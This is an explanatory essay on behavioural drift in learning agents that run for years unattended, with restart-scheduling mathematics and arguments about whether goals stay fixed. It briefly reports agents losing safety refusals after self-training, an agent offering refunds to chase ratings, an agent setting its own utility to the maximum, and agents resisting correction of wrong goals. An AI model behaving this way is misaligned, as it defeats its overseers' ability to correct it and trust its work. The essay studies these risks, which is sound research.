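# Behavioural drift in learning agents that run for years without human contact

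## What can change in an agent that runs for years

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. Most agents today use a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to choose each action by writing it out. A long-lived learning agent acts over months or years and carries changes forward, so something it encountered in March can alter what it does in November. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in such an agent's behaviour that nobody chose, measured against a stated baseline.

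Drift is hardest to deal with when nobody is around to notice it. An agent might run an instrument hut on an ice sheet, or a probe too far away to talk to, and keep learning for a decade without anyone inspecting its work. Current agents are far from this. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes systems that keep going for hours, days or weeks. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that makes lasting changes to itself, based on its own experience, to do better later. It calls the fully autonomous version, with no human intervention, "aspirational".

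### The parts that can change

The most fundamental part of an agent that can change is its weights, the numbers that determine how its network turns input into output. Developers set them in training and usually freeze them before release. But an agent can also keep training after release, sometimes on tasks it has made up for itself, and this changes its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on models before and after they had trained on their own data, and every model scored worse afterwards. They call harmful change that an agent produces in itself "misevolution".

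The working context is the text available to the model at a given moment: its instructions, recent events and the output of its last few actions. It empties when a session ends, but its effects can last because whatever goes into long-term storage passes through it first. Where several agents share a long task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that one agent can also pick up drift from the context it receives.

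An agent's stored memory carries over from one session to the next. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this process in the AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of language-model agents pursue goals on their own computers. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, adds the note to the end of its memory and starts a new session. When the memory grows too long, the agent shortens it and can lose information. For example, an agent occasionally leaves out the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

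Some agents can also edit their own instructions, in a file that describes their role and manner. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) points out that if the software loads this file into every session, an edit changes the agent's behaviour at once. Edits to the file are easy to check because a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. But a reviewer could read a whole memory store without knowing how strongly any entry will affect later decisions, and would learn almost nothing from inspecting the weights. According to Tallam, the parts with the most influence on behaviour are also the hardest to inspect.

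An agent's tools and skills also change, because agents write small programs for themselves and reuse them, or download other people's. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential security holes in more than three-quarters of cases. The harness is the software that feeds the model its context, stores its memory and carries out its actions. It can change when it is updated, when a disk fills up, or when the agent edits its own workflow.

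Hardware changes even when nobody edits the agent. Storage wears out, sensors lose their calibration, and a flipped bit can corrupt even weights that are meant to stay frozen. The environment also changes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists users who revise their preferences and tools that return new observations. An agent that hasn't changed internally can therefore end up doing the wrong thing, because its habits no longer suit its conditions.

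Changes to one of these parts affect the others. An edited instruction changes what an agent attends to, which changes what it stores, and the stored material may later become data for retraining the agent.

### Ten years at a remote station

Suppose an agent tends an unstaffed weather station that has a diesel generator. It starts up once a day, reads its memory file and the instruments, does any necessary work, rewrites the file and shuts down. Over ten years it runs about 3,650 sessions, and its weights never change.

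An agent's behaviour can drift because its notes change, even if its network stays the same. For example, an agent might write in its notes file in session 40, "In hard frost the low-oil alarm sounds for a minute after starting. Wait, then check again." The file has a length limit, so later sessions shorten the note. By session 300 it reads "Low-oil alarm in frost is usually false." By session 900 it no longer mentions frost, and by session 2,000 it reads only "Ignore low-oil alarm". The agent then ignores a real alarm, and the engine runs out of oil. Each edit was a fair abbreviation of the previous version, and the same network would still check the oil if given the session 40 file.

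The number of sessions matters so much because small risks of loss compound. If each rewrite preserves a given qualification with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that it survives 3,650 rewrites is 0.999^3650, or about 2.6 per cent. At 0.9999, the chance is about 69 per cent. These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, because real rewrites are not independent. An agent may copy one entry faithfully for years and drop another in the first week.

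The station is invented, but experiments have shown the mechanism in real agents. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured memory decay in agents with frozen weights. An agent's behaviour can change along with its recall. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair, then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), experimenters planted biased entries among neutral ones in the agents' memories. Even a small fraction of biased entries was enough to produce almost the maximum shift in the agents' use of tools.

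### Competence, beliefs and goals

A visitor to the station who saw the agent silence the alarm could not tell from that alone what had gone wrong. The agent might have lost the procedure for reading the oil gauge (a failure of competence), have a false entry in memory about a broken sensor (a failure of belief about the world), or have acquired a tendency to clear anything that interrupts the day's measurements (a failure of goals or dispositions). Each needs a different repair. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent a working procedure and the correct facts, and see whether it resumes checking the oil. Zhu and colleagues use similar reasoning within the memory system. They supply the right records directly, and if the answer is still wrong, the fault lies in how the model uses them.

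Networks that keep training can lose old skills, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, so training on something new can overwrite something old. Designers of continual learners have to balance stability, which preserves old knowledge, against plasticity, which allows new learning.

Goals are harder to identify precisely. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not that situation is arising now. Goal drift is movement of an agent's conduct away from the objective it was given. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent has a memory full of cases where a refund led to a good rating, and it begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Its belief that refunds please customers is probably accurate, but it now works for the rating instead of the firm's interests.

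The categories overlap. Shao and colleagues also studied a computer-operating agent that had trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had once refused and no longer avoided phishing sites. They describe this loss of a disposition as catastrophic forgetting. Dispositions can also change without anyone noticing. If the station has no fire for nine years, the logs from those years contain no direct evidence of how the agent would handle one.

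### Telling drift from learning

The mechanisms that produce drift also produce learning that owners want. *Learning on the Job* (2026) covers agents that have frozen weights and an external memory, and that receive verdicts and corrections after they produce results. One of them reached 2.6 times the success rate of a comparable system limited to looking things up in a fixed store. Using this method, the agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed. Owners would welcome such a large change in behaviour, so the size of a change cannot determine whether it counts as drift. Before the run begins, somebody has to record what the agent does now and which parts of its behaviour are allowed to change.

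A baseline that moves with the agent is close to useless. If each day is compared only with the day before, a slow enough change never shows up, however far it goes. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) therefore fixes the baseline when the agent is authorised and never updates it. In one 300-step simulation, safe read-only actions fell from 72 per cent of the total to 26 per cent, while riskier writing and sending rose from 20 per cent to 70 per cent. The agent never broke a rule, because the rules allowed each individual action, and only the comparison with the original mix of actions revealed the change.

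A fixed baseline has its own drawback, because conditions change and the old conduct may become wrong. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) allows for some variation by comparing an agent with a set of acceptable ways to do the task. Drift begins at the step after which the agent's actions can no longer follow any of them to the end. The agent may still return to acceptable behaviour for a while, so a good week is weak evidence that it hasn't drifted. This method works if the task is short enough for someone to list the acceptable versions, but nobody can list them for ten years of weather. A baseline for the station would probably have to specify a few things that must hold whatever happens, such as checking the oil before dismissing an alarm, and leave the rest open.

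A measured departure is only a reason to look closer. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a scheme that requires a reviewer to examine any agent that moderately exceeds its drift threshold, because some excesses are harmless novelty.

### What people supply

People do a lot of work even in the runs that look most independent. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a machine that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. He reads the proposed changes and merges them himself. The organisers of the AI Village try hard to stay out of the way, but they still set a new goal most weeks and send perhaps one to four steering messages in between. They also fix technical faults and approve messages to strangers. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village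 has since grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day, but each goal still lasts only one to three weeks.

An agent without human contact receives no human correction, new instructions or hands-on repairs. Its harness can repeat the original instructions every morning for ten years, which helps against forgetting, but it cannot supply new ones when the situation changes and the originals no longer fit.

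I think losing an outside judge is the most serious of these losses, because it removes the standard for identifying errors.

An agent without human contact still gets feedback on some mistakes through their physical effects. If it mismanages its batteries, for example, they run flat. But it gets no feedback when it files wrong rainfall figures that nobody reads. Mistakes of that kind can persist indefinitely, and they can enter the agent's memory as precedents.

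Agents may fail to use even the feedback they do receive. In *MerchantBench*, a test in which agents run a simulated online business for a year, some agents failed to respond to delayed consequences, and some used their memories to reinforce wrong assumptions. Tallam worries about the extreme case, where an agent's own output becomes what it learns from. Such an agent could grow steadily more consistent with itself and less tied to anything outside itself.

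### Reset, rollback and rejuvenation

Software aging is the build-up of errors or lost resources that makes a running program slower or more likely to fail. Engineers have long countered it with rejuvenation, which means stopping the program before it fails, cleaning its internal state and restarting it. At the station, a nightly reboot would free any memory the harness had failed to release, but it would not remove "Ignore low-oil alarm".

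A reset goes further and restores some or all of the agent's state to its starting condition. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes one version, which clears the accumulated context and starts again from the original prompts. A full reset at session 2,000 would remove the bad advice along with everything useful the agent had learned about frost. The agent would then have only its day-one knowledge, while the station would be more than five years older.

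A rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a state saved some time after the start. This keeps more of the learning than returning it to its starting state would, but it removes the problem only if the checkpoint predates it. A checkpoint from session 1,500 would restore a file that had already lost the information about the frost.

Restoring only part of an agent can leave much of its drift in place. Tallam gave an agent instructions to be decisive, let it build up memories under them, and then put the original cautious instructions back while leaving the memories alone. A second model rated the agent's decisive manner at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new instructions with memory, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The trial used five tasks and a single model family, so the fraction itself deserves little weight. Even a full restoration of the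 agent does not undo damage it has already caused, such as a seized engine.

### Evidence from shorter and simpler cases

No one has observed a learning agent run for years without human contact. The existing evidence is indirect, and each kind leaves out some feature the station would have.

Engineers can use reliability mathematics to calculate the best time to restart a machine whose hazard rate (its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) rises with age. The calculation requires that rate, which nobody has measured over years for a learning agent. Philosophers have argued that a capable agent has reason to protect its existing goals. This argument applies best to an agent that foresees how a change will affect it, and an agent that shortens a note about an oil alarm may not foresee how the edit will affect it.

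Studies of software aging measure real machines over real time, but the programs they measure do not learn. Researchers can observe forgetting in networks that keep training, but most of those experiments use narrow tasks and give the network no standing instructions to depart from. Experiments on language-model agents include instructions and memory but do not run for years. For example, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. No hardware wears out in the simulation, and the only unexpected events are those the designers included.

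Of the machines people have left running, spacecraft come closest to being unattended, though engineers still send them commands. The AI Village's agents, which have maintained continuous memories since April 2025, are among the longest-running language-model agents, but they hear from a person nearly every week.

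## The mathematics of when to restart an aging system

Anyone who leaves a machine alone for years has to decide beforehand when it should restart itself. Restarting too often wastes working time, but restarting too rarely lets errors build up until the machine fails. In 1995, Huang, Kintala, Kolettis and Fulton showed how to calculate when to restart, after seeing telecommunications billing software crash or hang when it ran for a long time. Their model of planned restarts, known as rejuvenation, is still the usual starting point.

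### Four states and a waiting time

In the model, a program is always in one of four states, which are sound, failure-probable, failed and restarting. It starts out sound and after a while becomes failure-probable, meaning it still works but could fail. It then either fails and needs repair, or restarts before it fails. Both repair and restart return it to the sound state. At the weather station, the agent would be sound while its notes were accurate, failure-probable once they included "Ignore low-oil alarm", and failed when the engine ran out of oil.

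Huang and colleagues gave every change of state a constant rate. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, dropped that restriction and asked how long a program should stay in the failure-probable state before it restarts. If it restarts T days after entering that state, its long-run cost per day (with some of their symbols simplified) is

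C(T) = [aA × F(T) + bB × (1 − F(T))] ÷ [M + A × F(T) + B × (1 − F(T)) + W(T)]

- M is the mean number of days the program stays sound.
- F(T) is the chance that it fails within T days of entering the failure-probable state, so 1 − F(T) is the chance that it lasts until the restart.
- A is the mean length of a repair in days, and a is the cost of each of those days.
- B is the mean length of a restart in days, and b is the cost of each of those days.
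- W(T) is the mean number of days the program works in the failure-probable state before it fails or restarts. It equals the integral of 1 − F(t) from 0 to T.

The formula divides the average cost of one full cycle by the cycle's average length. Dohi and colleagues assume that a repair takes longer than a restart and costs more per day.

The best time T to wait before restarting provably depends on how the hazard rate behaves in the failure-probable state. If the rate rises steadily, there can be exactly one best T, but the program should restart at once if the rate starts high enough, and never restart if the rate rises too little. If the rate is constant or falling, the best policy is always either to restart as soon as the failure-probable state begins or never to restart.

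An operator might decide each morning whether to restart the system or wait another day. Waiting delays the restart but risks a failure, which is worse than a restart. Under a constant hazard rate, the choice is the same every morning, so if waiting is right today, it will be right tomorrow too. Under a falling rate, the case for waiting keeps getting stronger, so it never makes sense to wait for a while and then restart. Under a rising rate, the risk of waiting one more day can start below the benefit of delaying the restart and later exceed it. The best time to restart is when the two are equal.

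### A worked schedule

Suppose a program stays sound for 30 days on average, then enters a weak state and fails after another 30 days on average. The time from entering the weak state to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2, so the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time spent in that state. Repairing a failure takes 10 days at a cost of 2 a day, for a total of 20, and a restart takes 4 days at 1.5 a day, for a total of 6.

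| Wait after the weak state begins | Chance of failing first | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.176 |
| 7 days | 4% | 0.160 |
| 14 days | 16% | 0.170 |
| 30 days | 54% | 0.223 |
| Never restart | 100% | 0.286 |

The best time to restart is after almost exactly 7 days, when the hazard rate has reached about 1.2 per cent a day. A failure costs 14 more than a restart, or about 13 after allowing for the longer repair, which postpones the next cycle. Multiplying 13 by 1.2 per cent gives 0.16, the expected extra cost of waiting another day. This equals the average daily cost under this policy, so waiting longer would raise the average.

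If the time to failure had the same mean but a constant hazard rate, restarting at once would be best, at a cost of 0.176 a day. If a restart also took nine days instead of four, restarting at once would cost 0.346 a day. Never restarting would still cost 0.286 a day, so it would be best to let the program run until it failed.

Dohi and colleagues doubted the original model's assumption that repair renews a program. They thought it often doesn't, because the program may resume from a saved state that still needs cleaning. Their second model therefore adds a restart after every repair. This makes failures more expensive and, with the figures above, shortens the best wait from 7 days to about 5.

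Using these formulas requires knowing F, the distribution of failure times. Dohi and colleagues devised a way to estimate the best wait before a restart from a list of past failure times, without assuming that F is Weibull or has any other particular shape. A firm that runs hundreds of copies of a program can collect such a list, but the owner of a single agent on an ice sheet can't. If that agent always restarts before it fails, nobody learns when it would have failed.

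### When the weak state is hidden

The seven-day rule also requires detecting when the weak state begins, and Dohi and colleagues assume that this moment is observable. The station's agent would give no sign of this change, because its notes would look as tidy after losing the word "frost" as before.

A simple timer that resets at each restart can still help. Suppose the sound stage and the weak stage each have a constant rate and last 30 days on average. Just after a restart, the program's overall hazard rate is zero because the program is sound and has to weaken before it can fail. The longer it runs without failing, the more likely it is to be in the weak stage, so the overall rate rises to 1.7 per cent a day by day 30 and 2.5 per cent by day 90, approaching a ceiling of 3.3 per cent. Two constant-rate stages in a row therefore produce a rising overall rate, which is the condition for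 a best waiting time.

However, a blind timer can save little. With the same repair and restart costs, the best timer in this case runs for about 63 days and gives a cost of 0.279 a day, only about 2 per cent less than never restarting. An operator who could see the weak state would restart as soon as it appeared, which would lower the cost to 0.176 a day, so detecting the weak state saves far more here than setting the timer well.

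Inspections can recover part of that difference. In *Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies*, Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues (2025) designed a mixed policy for the software that controls a computer network. They assume that the controller takes 4 hours on average to develop an error and another 14 hours to fail. A timer triggers a diagnostic test, and the result determines whether the controller restarts at once or waits for another test. After a fixed number of tests, it restarts regardless of the results. In their model, this policy made the controller more reliable than a timer alone did, with a modest loss of working time. The average time to failure is not enough to set a good timer, since the schedules became inaccurate when they replaced their timing distributions with constant-rate ones that had the same averages.

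The policy allows for tests that miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has weakened, and a test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time in either state. A positive result raises the chance to 69 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 3 per cent, so the system can safely wait longer. Carnevali and colleagues note that repeating the test reduces mistakes. That works in their setting because a passing surge in load can distort a single reading. It would work less well for an agent whose test never covers the oil alarm, since every repetition would miss the same fault. Their controller also relies on a second machine to judge the readings it sends.

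### Missions with no repair

Average cost per day is a poor guide to when to restart a system if nobody can repair a failure. In the worked schedule, a failed program always comes back after ten days, but a probe that stops responding near an outer planet may never recover. In *On-board preventive maintenance*, Tai, Chau and colleagues (1997) studied deep-space missions lasting more than ten years. They used a mathematical model to find the duty period, their term for the interval between on-board maintenance sessions, that would maximise the spacecraft's reliability.

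A simplified example shows why such an interval exists. Suppose a computer passes through two stages before it fails for good, each ending at a constant rate after an average of 1,000 days, and every restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it. Without restarts, it has a 12 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Restarting every 100 days raises the chance to 84 per cent, and restarting every 14 days raises it to 95 per cent. Restarting every day lowers it to 69 per cent, because the small risks of 3,650 restarts add up. The best schedule therefore depends heavily on the danger of a restart, which is hard to measure when it is that small.

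When in the day a system restarts can also matter. In *Software Rejuvenation Impacts on a Phased-Mission System for Mars Exploration*, Ballerini, Carnevali and colleagues (2013) modelled one day in the life of a rover whose flash memory ages. Without a restart, the rover completed the day with probability 0.99498. A restart just before it went to sleep raised this to 0.99513, and one in the middle of the day, before its surface work, raised it to 0.99541. However, the restart before sleep was more likely to leave the memory in good condition at the end of the day. For a rover that has to work every day for ten years, that could outweigh the small advantage of the midday restart. Ballerini and colleagues assumed the timings because they had no real data on them, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact probabilities.

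### The hazard rate of language-model agents

The case for using any of these schedules with a language-model agent depends on whether its hazard rate rises as it runs. Researchers disagree about this even for tasks that take hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, defined as the time a person would need. An agent with the same chance of failing in each of those minutes has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work would succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. The fit was decent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. A constant rate implies 80 per cent success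 on tasks of about 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

If an agent's hazard rate were constant, restarting it would achieve nothing, because an old agent would be no more likely to fail than a new one. If the rate fell over time, restarting would do harm. Ord later moved to the view that the rate falls. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that fitted Weibull curves to each model. A shape parameter below 1 means a falling rate, and the estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people.

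But a failure rate can appear to fall when it does not, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a steady 10 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half a steady 1 per cent. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed and most of those remaining are at easy ones, so the average has dropped to about 1.6 per cent, even though the risk on each task is unchanged. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it undermines the later conclusion, because the METR curves are just as compatible with hazard rates that are constant or rising within each task.

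Running the same task several times helps because the difficulty stays fixed. When Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs, he found no evidence of a falling failure rate. He found some evidence of a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of two data releases. This result depends on the assumption that the first part of a long task is no harder than the same work set as a short task.

Zhao tested that assumption on a chain of simple sums, and it did not hold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one model, GLM-4.5 Air, which stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1 per cent of short tasks and 25 per cent of very long ones. Long tasks can evidently be harder from the start, which makes success fall faster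 with length even if the agent doesn't deteriorate as it works.

Zhao also compared the first and second halves of the same runs, which does not require the assumption. In at least some instances of the task, the risk built up faster in the second half. That is better evidence of a rising rate than any of the curves, though it comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models through 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined roughly geometrically with task length, as it would if each step carried the same independent risk of failure. But in the longer attempts, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this fall as a rising hazard rate, but it is weak evidence for that, because a hazard rate counts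 only runs that have not yet failed, while this average includes runs that have already gone wrong and seldom recover. Most of the models also date from 2024, and newer ones can complete far longer tasks.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A more specific reason to expect a rising rate is that agents' mistakes can cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total and gave them every number and the full method, so the models only had to carry it out carefully. They then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering did resist the effect, and many agents now use such models.

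The pattern also appears in ordinary work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' runs step by step. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Difficult tasks probably account for part of the increase, since they make errors likely at every step. Feedback also helped agents recover. Software agents still solved the task in 72 per cent of runs that contained a mistake, because failing tests exposed the problem, while computer-use agents did so in only 19 per cent.

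An agent of this kind resembles the program with a hidden weak state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In the paper's example, at each step a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If contamination is permanent, only about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 per cent survive. Although every rate in the model is constant, the overall hazard rises for a run that starts clean, for the same reason as in the program with two 30-day stages.

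Zhao found some direct evidence that a fresh start can help. When he gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. The improvement may have come from the shorter input or from the removal of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also depended on Zhao supplying a starting value he knew to be correct, whereas an agent that restarts from its own wrong total will carry the error forward.

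None of these experiments measures a hazard rate over years. They measure time in steps or minutes of work, and the models' weights don't change. The station's agent begins each day with an empty context, so whatever builds up within a session disappears that night. The notes file lasts, and nobody knows how the risk of failure changes over thousands of rewrites.

### When a restart erases learning

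In the four-state model, a restart makes a program as good as new. This assumption can fail for a learning agent because the fault may survive the restart or the restart may remove something valuable.

The closest evidence on the first comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a language model to trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. The tasks were short and the model's labels may contain errors, so the proportions may not hold for a remote station. The same problem probably arises there, though, because an agent with the same weights is liable to make the same choice again in the same situation.

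The best policy can change if restarts sometimes fail to clear the fault. In the constant-rate version of the worked schedule, restarting at once costs 0.176 a day and never restarting costs 0.286. If restarts can fail and the operator keeps trying until one works, restarting beats doing nothing only when each attempt has more than about a 57 per cent chance of success. Wang and colleagues' success rate of 35 out of 95, or 37 per cent, is below that threshold.

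The calculation can include the loss of learning as a cost. In the original schedule a restart costs 6. Suppose the agent then has to relearn the site, at a further cost of 6 in poor work, while a repair after a failure leaves its learning intact. The best wait grows from 7 days to about 24, and the cost per day rises to 0.266, only slightly better than the 0.286 for never restarting. If relearning costs more than about 12.3, the agent should never restart on a schedule. If failures destroy the learning too, the best wait with a relearning cost of 6 shortens to about 14 days.

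A single penalty for relearning still leaves out the danger while the agent relearns. An agent that has never seen a hard frost may be most likely to fail in its first winter. Its hazard rate would fall as it learned about the site and rise later as its notes decayed. Dohi and colleagues' theorem covers rates that only rise or only fall, so it doesn't give a schedule for this agent. After every full reset, the agent would have to survive another first winter. One of Mittal's results suggests the same danger on a much smaller scale. When he shortened the history that models could see and had them carry a summary forward instead, their success fell faster as tasks grew longer.

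The formula also averages over an endless series of identical cycles. In the worked schedule a cycle lasts about 41 days, so ten years would contain nearly 90 cycles and the average would be informative. But if drift takes years to become dangerous, the run might contain only two or three cycles, and they would differ because a reset renews the agent but not the station.

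## Arguments about whether an agent's goals stay fixed

The restart calculations assume that an agent does nothing to prevent drift, but a capable agent might foresee a change in its goals and prevent it. Some writers argue that almost any capable agent would do so, and that its goals could last for millions of years. Others have found conditions under which an agent that starts out well can gradually change itself for the worse.

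### Why an agent might protect its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known argument for stability. An agent chooses actions by their effect on its present goals, and changing those goals is one such action. Suppose an agent wants to preserve books, and an arsonist offers to rewrite it so that it enjoys burning them. The rewritten agent would be content, but the agent making the decision still wants to preserve books, so it refuses. Because the same reasoning works for almost any goal, Omohundro expects advanced systems of any design to tend to protect their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract this.

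One argument concerns an agent's utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) accepts that designers might at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. It expects an agent that can reason about its future to write those goals out clearly, so that later versions of itself can follow them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that such an agent would keep copies of its data in different places and check them for errors.

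Omohundro also described exceptions. A defeated agent might accept altered goals to avoid being destroyed, and an agent in a conflict might make itself want revenge in order to deter attackers. If a utility function took up a lot of storage, an agent might delete the parts it never expected to use. Omohundro thought this last case unlikely, but the weather station's agent deletes its notes in much the same way.

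*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals. On this view, rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement by not pursuing it. One reply is that the agent decides beforehand, while it still has the goal and can see that dropping it will make success less likely. Whoever is right, a designer can build an agent that judges the future by its present goals. Omohundro's argument would apply to that agent because of its design, not simply because it is intelligent.

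### When a rational agent keeps its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically which designs have this property. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step. It multiplies the utility of each later step by a further factor γ, a number below 1, so distant steps count for less.

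A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by adopting one that gives everything the maximum score of 1. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, and then has no reason to play well.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its own behaviour as if it will always follow its present policy. It therefore rates changing itself the same as staying unchanged, and it may damage itself by accident.

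A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act. A realistic chess player would foresee that its altered self would lose games, so it would leave the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions by the original utility function.

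The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopted a successor that would act worse after some observation that could occur. Keeping the original policy would have had a higher expected score, so adopting the successor was not optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument applies to each later change. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that restriction, so their agent can rewrite itself freely, for example to run faster, and still act equally well.

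The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each change to itself will do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and beliefs about the world do not depend on which changes it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might act terribly in others. The model also leaves out changes that come from outside, such as disk corruption.

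Ordinary learning isn't self-modification in this model either. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which improve through trial and reward, follow a single policy throughout. That policy is a fixed rule for choosing the agent's next action based on everything it has experienced, and the rule already includes the learning. Likewise, the station's agent doesn't modify itself when it shortens a note. Its frozen network follows one rule throughout, and forgetting about the frost is part of that rule. The theorem doesn't apply here because a policy that forgets something important was never optimal.

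Stable goals can also be a problem. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. It may also stop exploring, because trying new things usually lowers the utility it expects. Such an agent could keep its original goal for ten years at the station while its knowledge of the site went out of date.

### Storing goals without error

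Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution run by AI could hold to almost any set of goals for millions of years. They assume the AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and they claim only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. A computer can copy a digital mind exactly, whereas people lose detail when they pass on their values through teaching and writing.

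Ordinary computer working memory makes roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. If an agent's weights and files take up 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte, about 150 bits will flip every day, or nearly 550,000 over ten years.

If the station keeps three copies, compares them every day and resets each bit to the majority value, an error can last only if the same bit flips in at least two copies on the same day. For any one bit, the chance of this on a given day is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 6.75 × 10⁻²². Across 10¹³ bits and ten years (3,650 days), the chance of any lasting error is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000.

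Frequent repair removes single errors before a second one can combine with them. The chance of a lasting error would be about 0.9 per cent if the station compared its copies only once a year, and about 9 per cent if it waited until the end of the ten years. Extra copies also help, since the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as their number grows. Finnveden and colleagues add that the same method can protect calculations. The system runs each part on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common answer.

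These figures hold only if faults are independent. A fire or a faulty repair program could ruin all three copies at once. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such an event each year would add a risk of about 1 per cent over the ten years, 400 times the figure for random bit flips. Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies across distant sites, which isn't possible with a single hut.

Error correction also protects only the stored data. If the agent writes "Ignore low-oil alarm", all three copies will preserve the bad advice. Even a perfect copy of a good instruction does not determine how an agent will interpret it in a new situation. The words "keep the generator in good condition" could remain intact for ten years while the agent's idea of good condition changed.

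### Why AI goals might still drift

Finnveden and colleagues compare possible changes in an AI's goals with changes in human values, which can shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. They suggest that humans respond this way at least partly because it was useful to their ancestors. If developers understood how training shaped an AI's goals, they could reduce or remove such causes of change. An AI that explicitly pursued almost exactly what its training rewarded would also have little reason to develop these responses.

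An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning new facts and adjusting its rules of thumb to local conditions. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that learns can still change its behaviour. If the AI's goals are in a separate component, such as an explicit utility function, learning may leave them unchanged. But if they are spread across the same habits of thought that learning adjusts, as human values seem to be, nobody can be confident that new experience will never shift them.

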